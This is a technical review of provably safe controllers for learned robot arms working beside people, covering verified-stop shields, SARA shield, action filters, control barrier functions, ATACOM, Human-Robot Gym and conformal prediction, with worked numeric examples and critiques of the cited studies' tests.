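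The previously verified stop needs no new check after the person moves, because its verification already covered every position the person could reach before the arm came to rest.

This argument doesn't depend on the neural network, so the arm will still stop in time even if the network is untrained or badly wrong. The argument also holds when the computer is slow, as long as the controller treats a late result as a failed check. Thumm and Althoff report an average of 0.5 ms per check on a laptop, well within the 4 ms cycle. They give no worst case, but under this rule a late result would make the robot less productive but not less safe.

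The argument does depend on assumptions about the person, the sensors and the arm:

- **Human speed.** Thumm and Althoff assume that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s. Thumm and colleagues later assumed 1.6 m/s for any body part approaching the robot. Both papers cite the same standard, ISO 13855, for these different values. Over a full 0.225 s stop, the lower value reduces the reserved distance by 9 cm.
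- **Sensing.** The system must locate every relevant part of the body to within a known error. Thumm and colleagues add a bound on the delay. Both teams suggest motion tracking. Light curtains would also work, according to Thumm and Althoff, but the arm would have to move more cautiously.
- **Tracking.** The arm must follow its planned trajectory, including the stop. Thumm and Althoff assume that it does so exactly, which no physical arm does. Thumm and colleagues instead assume a maximum deviation and enlarge the robot's reachable set to include it.

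### The 2022 simulations

Thumm and Althoff present their shield as the first to give a learned arm controller provable safety near people. They tested it in simulation, using a motion-capture recording of a person who walks to a table and does a job with a wrench. To vary the recording, they shifted its position by up to 0.2 m in each horizontal direction and its start time by up to a second. Each training run had 6,000 episodes of at most 100 policy steps, or 20 seconds.

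In the first task, the arm had to reach random joint positions, some of which the person blocked. It had a safety-critical collision in about 20% of episodes without the shield and in none with it. Both policies ended with a success rate of about 65%, although the unshielded one learned slightly faster.

About 25% of the shielded policy's episodes ran out of time. Thumm and Althoff found that the person was blocking the way to most of the missed goals. A better policy could not have reached those goals, so the 65% understates how well both policies learned the task.

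In the second task, the shortest path to the goal led through the person. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes during the second half. Unlike the shielded arm, it never learned to get round the person to the goal.

The likely reason is that every collision ended the episode. An unshielded arm that heads for the goal hits the person and gains no experience of what lies beyond. A shielded arm stops before hitting the person, so the episode continues and later random movements may take the arm around them.

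Thumm and Althoff also ran the unshielded policy at 50 and 250 decisions per second and tried a large penalty for collisions. Neither change improved training, and they left the results out. Their published results therefore compare a shield only with no safety measure, so readers can't tell how close a well-tuned penalty or a constrained method would have come to the shield.

The absence of dangerous collisions in simulation mainly confirms that the software does what the proof requires. The proof already rules out such collisions whenever its assumptions hold, and a simulator can satisfy those assumptions by using exact positions and a recorded person who never lunges. Only measurements in a real cell can show whether real sensors and workers stay within the assumed bounds.

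### When a person walks into the stopped arm

In about another 10% of the first task's episodes, the person touched the shielded arm after it had stopped. Thumm and Althoff call these "safe collisions". They happen because the person's movements are a recording and don't respond to the robot. No shield of this kind can prevent them, because the arm has already done all that speed and separation monitoring requires.

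A failsafe trajectory does not remove all risk, because a person can still run into the stopped arm. Under the two-mass model, a hand that hits a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s can exceed the energy limit for a blunt contact. The arm's final position also matters, since a sharp part at head height is more dangerous than an arm folded against its base. The shield does not choose a good place to stop, and the arm ends up wherever braking takes it along the planned path.

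An engineer can reduce this hazard by covering sharp edges and keeping the planned paths below head height. The policy can also help if the reward encourages it to stay out of the worker's way. In Thumm and Althoff's set-up, the policy lost 1 point per step, and even a safe collision ended the episode. A policy could therefore gain slightly by waiting where the person was about to walk. Letting the episode continue after such a contact would remove that incentive.

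### Allowing contact when it is gentle enough

A shield that rules out contact with a moving arm keeps stopping when two people's worth of arms and one gripper share a small table. Thumm and colleagues therefore extended it to power and force limiting. Their version, **SARA shield**, keeps the cycle and the induction argument but changes the test. For each robot link, body part and time interval, a motion passes if

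$$\text{no contact is possible} \;\lor\; (\text{contact is free} \land T < T_{\text{free}}) \;\lor\; (\text{clamping is possible} \land T < T_{\text{clamp}}),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $T$ is the kinetic energy that the link could bring into the contact. $T_{\text{free}}$ and $T_{\text{clamp}}$ are the energy limits for that body part and tool shape.

The shield rejects a whole motion if any interval of it fails the check. Suppose the arm brakes towards a hand near the table. In the first interval it could only brush the hand, and its energy is below the limit for free contact. In the next interval the gripper could press the hand against the table, and the arm's energy is still above the lower limit for clamping. The shield rejects the motion, even if the arm would have slowed enough an instant later. To pass, the arm must start braking earlier, so that it is already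 slow enough when clamping becomes possible.

The classification has to be correct for every point on a link. It isn't enough to check that the point closest to the table is moving away, because the link may be rotating and its other end may be coming down. Thumm and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the speed at which any point of a capsule moves away from a surface:

$$\check{v} = n^\top \dot{p}_1 - \big(r + \lVert p_2 - p_1 \rVert\big)\,\lVert n \times \omega \rVert.$$

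The unit vector $n$ points away from the surface. The capsule has radius $r$ and angular velocity $\omega$, and its central line runs from $p_1$ to $p_2$. The first term is the speed at which one end moves away from the surface. The second is the most that rotation could reduce this speed anywhere on the link.

For example, if a link 0.4 m long with a radius of 0.06 m tilts at 1 rad/s while its end $p_1$ rises from the table at 0.3 m/s, the bound is $0.3 - 0.46 = -0.16$ m/s. Some point on the link may be moving down, so the shield can't use this bound to rule out clamping. At 0.5 rad/s, the bound is $0.3 - 0.23 = 0.07$ m/s, so every point is moving away from the table. The full test also subtracts allowances for measurement errors and for changes in speed within the interval.

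For a finger caught between two links of the arm, the shield applies a similar test to the links' relative motion. It skips pairs of links that cannot trap anything because of the robot's design or joint limits.

For a given link, the shield calculates the energy the whole arm would have if only the joints up to that link were moving. This does not require the direction of contact, which cannot be known beforehand. The shield compares the energy at the start and end of each interval with the limit. This can miss a brief peak in between, but the energy can hardly change much in an interval of a few milliseconds.

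Because most possible contacts are free ones, the arm can usually keep moving past a worker at a speed that the stop-before-contact shield would not allow. But the new test relies on two additional assumptions, that the person does not actively push into a harmful contact and that the program has a model of every fixed object against which the arm could trap someone.

### Force and pendulum tests

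Thumm and colleagues tested SARA shield on a physical Schunk arm. To test clamping, they drove the arm into a commercial force-measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They entered the person's position into the shield by hand, placing the body part exactly where the device stood. They tested four tool shapes against five body parts and measured each combination five times. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its force limit.

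For the sharp shapes, Thumm and colleagues had to calculate the force limits from the energy limits with

$$F = \sqrt{2KT},$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the body part. The standard's stiffness values are for blunt contacts. For edges and wedges, the tests therefore show that the arm kept to the energy it was given, but not that this energy leaves skin undamaged.

The shield limits only the first spike of force. If the arm then kept pressing on a trapped hand, the force could still exceed what the hand can withstand under sustained pressure. To prevent this, Thumm and colleagues mounted a force sensor on the tool and added a separate reaction that responds to contact within 100 ms. A cell with SARA shield also needs such a reaction and a way to release a worker whose hand is trapped under the gripper.

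To test free contact, they had the arm strike a pendulum and measured how high it swung. They varied the pendulum's weight from 1.1 to 6.1 kg and set the shield's energy limit to five values from 0.1 to 0.7 J. They ran five strikes for each combination except the heaviest pendulum at the highest limit, which they left out to protect the robot. The pendulum's energy, calculated from its height, never exceeded the limit.

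This test is less conclusive than the force measurements. Conservation of energy means that the pendulum can't receive more energy than the arm supplies, but Thumm and colleagues use it to argue the reverse, that the arm can't have had more energy than the pendulum received. The two energies are nearly equal only if the collision is elastic and the masses are similar. If the gripper and a pendulum of the same mass moved together after impact, the pendulum would receive only a quarter of the arm's energy.

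Thumm and colleagues noticed that the pendulum's energy was well below the limit at higher speeds, and suggest that the collisions may not have been elastic. The arm could then have exceeded its limit without this appearing in the pendulum measurements. They argue that the energy transferred would still have been safe for a person. That is a reasonable point about injury, but it does not verify the shield's calculation. Measuring the arm's speed just before impact would have tested that calculation more directly.

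### Shielding a policy that plans several actions ahead

In these tests the arm followed preset motions, not a learned policy. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues later applied the same kind of shield to learned policies on a real arm in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025). Their policies learned from human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the shield's proof is the same for both. The three tasks were sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a moving hand and feeding someone with a fork.

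Such policies output several actions at once. A shield that accepts one target at a time either stops the arm at each target or skips some. Römer and colleagues instead fit one smooth trajectory through all the actions and check it up to 1,000 times a second. In simulation, with a ball moving over the table, their method completed 69% of tasks when it ruled out contact with the moving arm and 72% when it allowed gentle contact. The one-target version completed 41% and 44%.

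Without any safety measure, the policy completed 91%, so the abstract's claim that the method preserves success rates does not fit the simulation well. However, an unsafe run labelled "OFF" averaged 70%. If this run used the same trajectory planner with the shield switched off, the planner caused the loss and the safety checks added almost nothing to it.

The simulation results are also evidence for braking along the planned path. With a control barrier function, a filter that can push the arm off its path to avoid the ball, the arm completed only 4% of the tasks. Römer and colleagues attribute this to the arm ending up in unfamiliar positions, where a policy trained on demonstrations tends to make mistakes. Reinforcement learning with the filter on would include such positions in training, so the resulting policy might cope better.

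Even braking can cause a policy to make errors if the arm never slowed without an apparent reason during training. To avoid this, Römer and colleagues left the joint speeds out of the policy's inputs, so the policy receives the same inputs whether the arm has paused at a position or is moving through it.

### What breaks the guarantee

The most obvious problem is a worker who moves faster than the assumed speed. Suppose that speed is 1.6 m/s and a worker's hand moves at 3 m/s to catch a falling part. During a 0.225 s stop, the hand covers 0.68 m, but the shield allows for only 0.36 m, so the arm may still be moving when they meet. Raising the assumed speed to 3 m/s would cover this case, but the arm would have to slow down or stop much more often.

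A hidden arm is harder to handle because the error may go unnoticed. If the robot blocks the camera's view of the worker's left hand, some tracking software fills in a plausible position, which the shield then treats as a measurement with a known error. If the program instead lets the possible error grow from the last measured position, the capsule grows by 0.8 m in half a second at 1.6 m/s, so the robot soon stops if the hand stays hidden.

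The capsules must also enclose everything that could collide. A capsule around the worker's hand does not cover a long screwdriver the worker is holding, and one around the gripper does not cover a part that sticks out by 20 cm. A second person whom the tracker does not follow has no capsule. In the clamping test, Thumm and colleagues use body-part thicknesses that 95% of people do not exceed, and they assume that someone informs the system when a larger person works beside the robot.

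Moving or adding objects near the robot can also break SARA shield's guarantee. If someone puts a crate on the table, the arm could trap a hand against it, but the program may classify the contact as free because its model doesn't include the crate. For a tool with an edge, the program would then allow 0.375 J on the hand instead of 0.02 J, almost 19 times the correct limit.

The stop itself can also take longer than planned. If a heavy part or a worn brake halves the achievable deceleration to 5 rad/s², a stop from 2 rad/s takes 0.41 s, and a person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 0.66 m instead of 0.36 m. The engineer should measure stopping times with the heaviest part, at full speed and in the least favourable posture, and use the longest result in the shield.

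While the arm runs, the controller can monitor several of these assumptions by comparing the arm's position with the plan, checking the age of each camera reading and calculating how fast the worker's hands are moving. If any value exceeds its bound, the controller should treat the check as failed and brake. Braking reduces the speed of any impact, but it does not restore the guarantee, because the arm begins to brake only after the assumption has failed.

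## Filters that correct the action, and training with a filter on

A shield that can only brake along the planned path often stops the arm when it could have moved aside. Other filters change the command itself. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to keep unsafe actions from reaching the robot: replacing them, projecting them onto the nearest safe action, and restricting the policy's choice beforehand, which is called masking.

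Suppose the gripper is 1.0 m from the worker, where the SSM formula limits its approach speed to 0.56 m/s. The policy can output any speed from −1 to 1 m/s, with negative values for retreat, and it outputs 0.8 m/s.

- **Replacement** discards the 0.8 and uses another action that the filter has verified. This can be a stop, as in the verified-stop shield, or a random speed between −1 and 0.56 m/s.
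- **Projection** uses the closest safe speed, 0.56 m/s.
- **Masking** lets the policy choose only among safe speeds. If the policy picks from a list of preset speeds, the program deletes the unsafe ones. For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range until it fits inside the safe one.

The formula that Krasowski and colleagues use requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, so here the safe range is −0.56 to 0.56 m/s. Shrinking the actions to fit turns an output of 0.8 into 0.45 m/s, but it also cuts a harmless output of 0.5 to 0.28 m/s and stops the arm from retreating at full speed.

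The three methods also give a learner different experience. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe range, so the learner tries the edge far more often than the interior. Replacing unsafe actions with a stop similarly makes stops too common. Random replacement spreads the attempts evenly over the safe range, which helps exploration but ignores what the policy has learned.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone that had to hold its position, using five training algorithms and ten random seeds for each. None of the filtered learners broke a safety limit. On the drone, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least. With projection, small rounding errors sometimes left the optimization problem with no solution. An action at the edge of the safe range also tends to leave fewer safe actions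 at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the engineer already has a suitable safety formula.

Neither task involves a person, and random replacement suits a drone better than a cobot, because an arm that moved in a random direction whenever the worker came close would be hard to work beside. The literature offers little direct guidance. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies of learning with hard safety guarantees, but only three concerned robot arms, of which one replaced actions and two projected them.

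### Projection with a control barrier function

A **control barrier function** (CBF) is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative when the state is safe. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h.$$

The constant $\gamma$ is positive. The arm may approach quickly when $h$ is large, but the permitted rate shrinks with $h$, and at $h = 0$ the value of $h$ may not fall any further. A system that starts safe and always meets this condition therefore stays safe.

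At each control step, the filter looks for the command $u$ closest to the policy's command $u_\pi$ that meets the condition:

$$\min_u\ \lVert u - u_\pi\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma h(x),$$

where $x$ is the current state. For many robots, $\dot h$ is a straight-line function of the command. The problem is then a quadratic program, a standard type that a computer can solve within milliseconds.

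Parma and colleagues include the minus sign, but Krasowski and colleagues omit it in their printed version. Without it, the condition would require $h$ to grow whenever it is positive, so the arm would have to keep retreating from a worker who was standing still.

Take a gripper at distance $d$ from a hand, with a margin of 0.25 m, and let the command $u$ be the gripper's approach speed. Then $h = d - 0.25$. If the hand approaches at speed $v_h$, the gap closes at $u + v_h$, and the condition becomes

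$$u \le \gamma(d - 0.25) - v_h.$$

With $\gamma = 2$ per second and a policy that outputs 0.8 m/s throughout, the filter gives these results.

| Distance | Speed limit, hand still | Speed after the filter, hand still | Speed limit, hand approaching at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.65 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0 |
| 0.35 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s | −0.3 m/s |
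| 0.25 m | 0 | 0 | −0.5 m/s |

A negative limit means the arm has to back away. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s could force it to retreat at the same speed. If the arm can't move that fast, or has a wall behind it, the quadratic program has no solution.

This example also assumes that the arm can change its speed instantly. Real motors can only accelerate or brake. The distance alone is then a poor choice for $h$, because the current acceleration changes the speed, and the distance only later. Subtracting the braking distance solves this. For a hand that stays still, with approach speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a_s$,

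$$h = d - C - \frac{v^2}{2a_s}, \qquad \dot v \le a_s\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right),$$

where $C$ is the margin. At $h = 0$, the filter demands a deceleration of exactly $a_s$, which the arm can deliver. Braking starts when $h$ falls to $v/\gamma$. At 0.8 m/s, this happens at $h = 0.40$ m if $\gamma$ is 2, but only at 0.08 m if $\gamma$ is 9.65, the value that Parma and colleagues use in their second controller. A larger $\gamma$ saves time but makes the arm brake later and harder.

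### Predicting the smallest gap during a stop

Parma and colleagues extend this idea to a moving worker. Their $h$ is the worst-case stopping gap that could also serve as a graded cost, and the program calculates it as follows:

1. The arm keeps its speed for the reaction time and then brakes at a constant rate.
2. The worker starts at the measured speed and keeps the measured acceleration throughout the stop.
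3. The program checks the distance at the start, at the end of the reaction time, when the arm comes to rest, and at any moment when the gap stops shrinking and begins to grow.
4. The smallest of these distances, minus $C$, is $h$.

Suppose an arm 1.0 m away approaches at 0.5 m/s. With Parma and colleagues' reaction time of 0.15 s and deceleration of 2.5 m/s², it travels 0.125 m and stops after 0.35 s. If the worker's hand approaches at 1.0 m/s, $h$ depends on the hand's acceleration.

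| Assumption about the hand | Hand covers | Smallest gap | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s, slowing at 2 m/s² | 0.23 m | 0.65 m | 0.40 m |
| 1.0 m/s, constant | 0.35 m | 0.53 m | 0.28 m |
| 1.0 m/s, speeding up at 2 m/s² | 0.47 m | 0.40 m | 0.15 m |
| 1.6 m/s, as in the classical rule | 0.56 m | 0.32 m | 0.07 m |

Using the measured acceleration lets the arm keep moving when a worker is about to stop, but it weakens the guarantee, because a hand that is slowing down can speed up again. The prediction covers only a worker whose acceleration stays as measured, apart from errors small enough for $C$ to absorb, whereas a rule based on 1.6 m/s covers every worker who stays below that speed. Parma and colleagues point out that the controller updates its prediction 500 times a second, but this helps only if the arm still has time to brake when the prediction changes.

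Acceleration is also hard to measure with a camera. If a program estimates it from three positions taken 1/30 s apart, a 1 cm error in one of them changes the result by at least 9 m/s². Smoothing the readings reduces this error but adds delay.

Parma and colleagues built two controllers around $h$. The first finds the joint accelerations closest to those that would follow the planned path, subject to the CBF condition for every pair of points on the arm and the worker. It does not limit how far the arm may swerve from the path. The second adds a variable that sets the pace along the path, from full speed down to almost zero. It balances deviation from the path against loss of pace, and sets a hard limit, called a tube, on how far each joint may deviate.

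In simulation, the mean deviation from the path was 3.84 cm with the first controller and 1.43 cm with the second, a reduction of 63%. On a real arm, the deviations were 2.32 cm and 1.13 cm, a reduction of about 51%. The second controller also reached 93% of the points it was meant to pass through, compared with 63% for the first, but it completed fewer laps.

The tube may have contributed little to this improvement. Parma and colleagues list its width as 4.43 radians (about 254 degrees) for the first two joints and four times that for the last two. If these figures are correct, the arm could swing almost anywhere without reaching the limit, and the improvement came from the slower pace and the penalty on deviation. An engineer who copies the method should choose a much narrower tube, based on the free space around the arm.

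The second controller has two fallbacks. If no command meets all the constraints, it halts progress along the path and brakes as hard as the motors allow. If the arm leaves the tube during this stop, the controller widens the tube to the current deviation and then only lets it shrink. If the solver doesn't finish within its 2 ms cycle, the controller repeats the previous command. This happened in 0.0004% of cycles, or about once every eight minutes. One repeated command changes little, but a run of them could matter, so the program should brake after a few in a row.

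Emergency braking of this kind is less reliable than a verified stop. The controller brakes because it can no longer find a safe command, and it hasn't checked that the arm will stop before the worker reaches it.

Both controllers filter a planned path, not the output of a learned policy. The CBF condition would carry over directly to a learned policy, because it depends only on the measured state and the command. Pace control would not carry over to a policy that outputs one target at a time, because it needs a path to slow down along, but a policy that outputs several actions ahead could provide one. The tracking results wouldn't carry over, because Parma and colleagues tuned the controller's weights on a fixed pick-and-place path.

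### Restricting actions to the tangent space

ATACOM (*acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold*) restricts the policy beforehand, so it doesn't have to correct actions afterwards. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, write each limit as $k(s) \le 0$ and add a variable $\mu$ for the room left before the limit, so that

$$k(s) + \mu = 0.$$

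The pairs of $s$ and $\mu$ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. At any point on it, the tangent space contains the directions of movement that keep the sum at zero. ATACOM converts each policy output into a movement in one of these directions. It also makes $\mu$ change more slowly as it gets smaller, so $\mu$ does not reach zero in finite time.

For the gripper and the still hand, $\mu$ is the distance left before the margin. In the simplest version, with $\mu$ in metres, an output $a$ becomes an approach speed of

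$$u = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\mu^2}}\,a.$$

An output of 1 therefore moves the gripper at 0.60 m/s when it has 0.75 m of room left, at 0.24 m/s with 0.25 m, and at 0.05 m/s with 0.05 m. The policy can output any number, but the same number produces a slower movement near the limit. The program doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem or keep a backup manoeuvre ready.

The formula slows a retreat just as much as an approach. A second term compensates for the hand's motion by adding a retreat at $v_h/(1+\mu^2)$. That is 64% of the hand's speed with 0.75 m of room left, and the hand's full speed at the limit. A third term pulls the system back towards the manifold if it has drifted off.

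The proof assumes that the limits are smooth functions and that no more of them are at their boundary at once than the robot has control inputs. For a six-jointed arm, the maximum is six. A worker leaning over the arm with both hands could exceed that, especially if some joints are also near the ends of their range. Liu and colleagues state that even this condition is not enough when the motors have limits. With bounded disturbances, the method guarantees only that any violation stays bounded.

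*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied an earlier version of the method to a robot working near people. A neural network estimated the distance from any point to a person's body in a given posture, which avoided building the body from simple shapes. With this controller, a real TIAGo++ robot delivered a cup of water beside a person who looked at a phone and reached for an orange. The robot avoided the person and kept the cup upright, but the safety of its movement depended on the accuracy of the network's distance estimates.

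In the 2024 paper's more demanding test of learning, a robot arm played air hockey and continued to train on the real table. Earlier ATACOM policies had learned only in simulation. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025) applies the method to robot foundation models, large pretrained networks that control robots from images and instructions. It places spheres around critical parts of the robot and runs the safety calculation more often than the model outputs actions, because the distances can change between outputs.

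### Which action to store

When a policy trains with a filter on, the simulator executes the filtered action. The learner records the state, the reward, the next state and either the proposed action or the executed one. In the example with the 0.56 m/s limit, the proposed action is 0.8 m/s and the executed action is 0.56 m/s.

Storing the proposed action treats the filter as part of the environment. The record is accurate, because an output of 0.8 in that state does lead to that result. Under projection, however, outputs of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 all produce the same movement and the same reward. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, then learns the same value for all three, so training doesn't move the policy back below the limit. The policy may end up outputting full speed all the time, with the filter determining the robot's actual speed.

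Storing the executed action gives the critic correct data about 0.56 but none about 0.8 in that state, so its estimate for 0.8 is an extrapolation. Training moves the policy towards actions with high estimates, and therefore towards those the critic overestimates. Because the filter stops the arm from executing these actions, no new data corrects the error. One remedy is to pass the policy's next action through the filter before the critic evaluates it, which requires running the filter more often.

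Krasowski and colleagues tested four kinds of record:

- the proposed action with the ordinary reward
- the proposed action with a penalty whenever the filter intervened
- the executed action with the ordinary reward
- two records for each intervention, one with the proposed action and a penalty, and one with the executed action.

On the drone, recording the proposed action with a penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. The reward was even higher than the average for the unfiltered learners. Recording the executed action helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement, probably because replacement changes the action more.

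The effect of storing executed actions also depends on the training algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) assumes that its data come from the current policy, but actions chosen by the filter do not. Krasowski and colleagues saw the clearest harm with PPO, and they recommend storing executed actions only with algorithms that can learn from other policies' data, such as soft actor-critic.

ATACOM removes the need to choose between storing the proposed action and the executed one. Its training procedure stores the policy's own output, because the translation into a safe movement is always the same in a given state. With a verified-stop shield, the robot may execute half of a planned motion and then brake. That movement doesn't correspond to any action the policy could have output, so storing the proposed action is simpler there too.

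### Penalising interventions

Because the filter corrects outputs above the limit, the policy may earn the same reward for them as for outputs within it. A penalty for corrections removes this equality, so training favors staying within the limit. With projection, the penalty can grow with the size of the correction, so an output of 1.0 m/s gets a larger penalty than one of 0.6 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues found that even a constant penalty worked on the drone.

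Penalizing interventions worked much less well in a task with moving obstacles. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mobile robot to reach buttons while avoiding moving objects. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else and performed the task much worse.

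The difference between the tasks may explain this. The drone earned the most reward by hovering at a point well inside its safe region, so avoiding interventions and earning reward required the same behavior. The mobile robot had to drive past obstacles to reach a button. A workbench arm is more like the mobile robot, because the parts it has to pick lie where the worker's hands are.

Thumm and colleagues therefore changed the action before the shield had to intervene. Their shield normally checks a few milliseconds of motion at a time. At the start of each action, they added a check that covers the whole action and the full stop after it. If this motion might hit an obstacle, they either drew random alternatives until one passed or shortened the movement so that it ended in free space. The shield stayed on, so a failure of the early check could not make the robot unsafe.

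The tests used a simulated six-jointed arm that reached for targets near a person, whose movements came from recordings. With the shield alone, the failsafe manoeuvre started in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% at the beginning of training. Both early checks cut the 2.5% to about 0.25%, or from ten interventions to about one in a full episode of 400 steps. Random alternatives did not reduce performance, and shortened movements reduced it slightly.

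A constrained learner was trained on the same task using the PID Lagrangian method, with a cost of 1 for each intervention. Even after exhaustive tuning, it could not learn a policy that both reached the targets and reduced interventions. Thumm and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the task.

The policy's limited inputs may also explain this. They included the offset to the target and the distance to the person's head, but nothing about the person's hands or velocity. The early checks, by contrast, used the full reachable set of the person's body.

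The intervention count also favours the early checks because it includes only failsafe manoeuvres. It leaves out the times an early check changed the policy's action, although the filter was overriding the policy then too. The drop to 0.25% therefore means smoother motion and fewer sudden stops, but it doesn't show that the policy had learned to keep out of the person's way.

### Human-Robot Gym

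Engineers can train with a shield from the start in *Human-Robot Gym*, a public simulator by Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024). It has eight tasks in which an arm works with a simulated person, and SARA shield is built in. Six tasks use SSM. The two handover tasks use PFL, and in this mode the shield slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any contact. In the earlier calculation, the blunt limit for a hand allowed 0.48 m/s, almost a hundred times faster, so the simulator understates how fast an arm could work under the energy limits.

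The simulated person follows motion-capture recordings made for each task. When the person has to wait for the robot, the program plays a short stretch of the recording back and forth at varying speed, which looks more natural than freezing the person. Users can add noise and delay to the measurements the policy receives.

The published results cover six tasks, with soft actor-critic as the basic algorithm and three variants that also learn from a scripted expert.

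| Task | Mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | SSM | Solved |
| Pick and place | SSM | Solved |
| Collaborative lifting | SSM | Partly solved |
| Robot-to-human handover | PFL | Partly solved |
| Human-to-robot handover | PFL | Not solved |
| Collaborative stacking | SSM | Not solved |

In pick and place, the task closest to the workbench example, the best variant succeeded in nearly every episode and outperformed the scripted expert. It earned extra reward for choosing actions similar to the expert's, so the expert had to be available throughout training. Anyone who already has a good scripted controller may not need a learned one. Starting episodes partway through an expert's run also helped in tasks where reward was rare.

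Thumm and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to difficult manipulation and complex human movement. The 5 mm/s speed may also have made the handovers harder, because the last centimetre takes two seconds at that speed.

They also tested whether the policy had merely memorised the recordings. For collaborative lifting, they trained on seven recordings and tested on the other two, and repeated this with five different splits. Reward and success were only slightly lower on the unseen recordings. This is encouraging, but the unseen recordings showed the same task. A new worker who hesitates when the arm swings past would be a harder test.

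Training took about 17.6 seconds per 1,000 policy steps on ten processor cores, or just under five hours for a million steps. The shield ran 25 times per policy step. At that training speed, an engineer has time to compare several penalties and several random seeds.

### Adding or changing the filter after training

A filter added only after training can put the arm in positions that the policy has never encountered. Römer and colleagues give this as the reason their policies failed with a CBF filter. The policy may also repeat the same blocked command until the worker moves away.

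A policy trained with the filter on may output dangerous speeds without it, because the filter has always corrected its speed. The filter therefore has to stay on in production, which is why Liu and colleagues keep ATACOM active after training.

Changing the filter's settings can also make a policy perform worse. If a safety engineer raises the assumed human speed from 1.6 to 2 m/s, the filter will intervene earlier and more often than it did in training. The arm is no less safe, but it may stall where it used to keep moving. Varying the assumed speed, the stopping time and the sensor delay during training prepares the policy for such changes. After any change to the filter, the engineer should rerun the simulated test episodes before production resumes, and retrain the policy if it completes noticeably fewer picks.

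## Testing whether the robot anticipates hazards

A robot can finish a test without a violation even if its policy has learned nothing about people. If the arm heads for the worker's hand on every pick and the filter stops it every time, the violation count stays at zero. The engineer therefore has to test separately whether the policy anticipates hazards.

A robot **anticipates** a hazard if it changes its motion before reaching a limit, based on where the worker is likely to go. An arm that brakes only when it reaches the limit is reacting late. An arm that always moves slowly may never reach a limit, but it is not anticipating hazards, because it moves the same way whatever the worker does. A stop triggered by the filter also does not count as anticipation by the policy.

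A rule that slows the arm as a hand gets closer is harder to tell apart from anticipation because it acts before the limit is reached. But it would also slow the arm for a hand that is about to withdraw. The test therefore needs pairs of trials in which the hand is equally far from the gripper and only its destination differs. In one trial, the worker reaches for the part that the arm is about to pick, and in the matched control, for a part off the arm's path. An arm that slows early in the first trial but not in the control is anticipating. The smoother speed curves that Abbas and colleagues recorded during collisions don't meet this definition.

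### What a forecast gains and what it risks

The SSM formula shows how much faster the robot could move with a forecast of the worker's approach speed. With the worker 1.0 m away and the same parameters as before, the allowed robot speed depends heavily on that forecast. The last column shows what happens if the worker actually approaches at 1.6 m/s from the moment the stop signal arrives.

| Expected approach | Allowed arm speed | Time to stop | Outcome at 1.6 m/s |
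|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s | 0.56 m/s | 0.38 s | Arm stops with 0.25 m to spare |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.95 m/s | 0.53 s | Contact after 0.43 s, arm still at 0.25 m/s |
| 0 (standing still) | 1.60 m/s | 0.79 s | Contact after 0.32 s, arm still at 1.16 m/s |

Assuming the worker will approach more slowly almost doubles or triples the arm's speed, but the arm can't stop in time if the worker speeds up. With a reflected mass of 4.26 kg, it would have about 0.14 J of kinetic energy at contact in the second case and 2.9 J in the third, compared with a limit of 0.49 J for blunt contact with a hand. Predicting from the worker's measured acceleration, as Parma and colleagues do, has the same weakness.

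It is safer to leave the worst-case filter in place and let the policy use its forecast within the filter's limits. If the policy expects the worker to reach for the left-hand tray, it can pick from the right-hand one, and a wrong guess slows the work without making it less safe. The arm saves time by stopping less often while staying within 0.56 m/s. To allow higher speeds, the engineer has to make the forecast part of the safety function and bound its errors.

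### Worst-case sets, learned forecasts and calibrated forecasts

A worst-case reachable set needs no forecast. It assumes that a hand moving at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 0.8 m of its present position after 0.4 s. A neural network trained on recordings of people can predict a much more precise position, but its accuracy is usually given as an average. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that its network's forecasts for 0.4 s ahead were off by 69 mm on average, compared with 88 mm when assuming that the person stays still. Most people move little in 0.4 s, so a low average error is almost no evidence that the network can predict a rare lunge.

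**Conformal prediction** turns such a forecast into a region that contains the true position with a chosen probability. Thumm and colleagues apply it to 13 body joints as follows:

1. A network predicts each joint's position and the scale of its own likely error.
2. The engineer runs the network on recordings that were not part of its training, and divides each actual error by the predicted scale. The results are called scores.
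3. For a permitted miss rate $\epsilon$ and $n$ calibration examples, the threshold is the $\lceil(1-\epsilon)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score.
4. In operation, the program places a sphere around each predicted position. Its radius is the threshold times the predicted scale.

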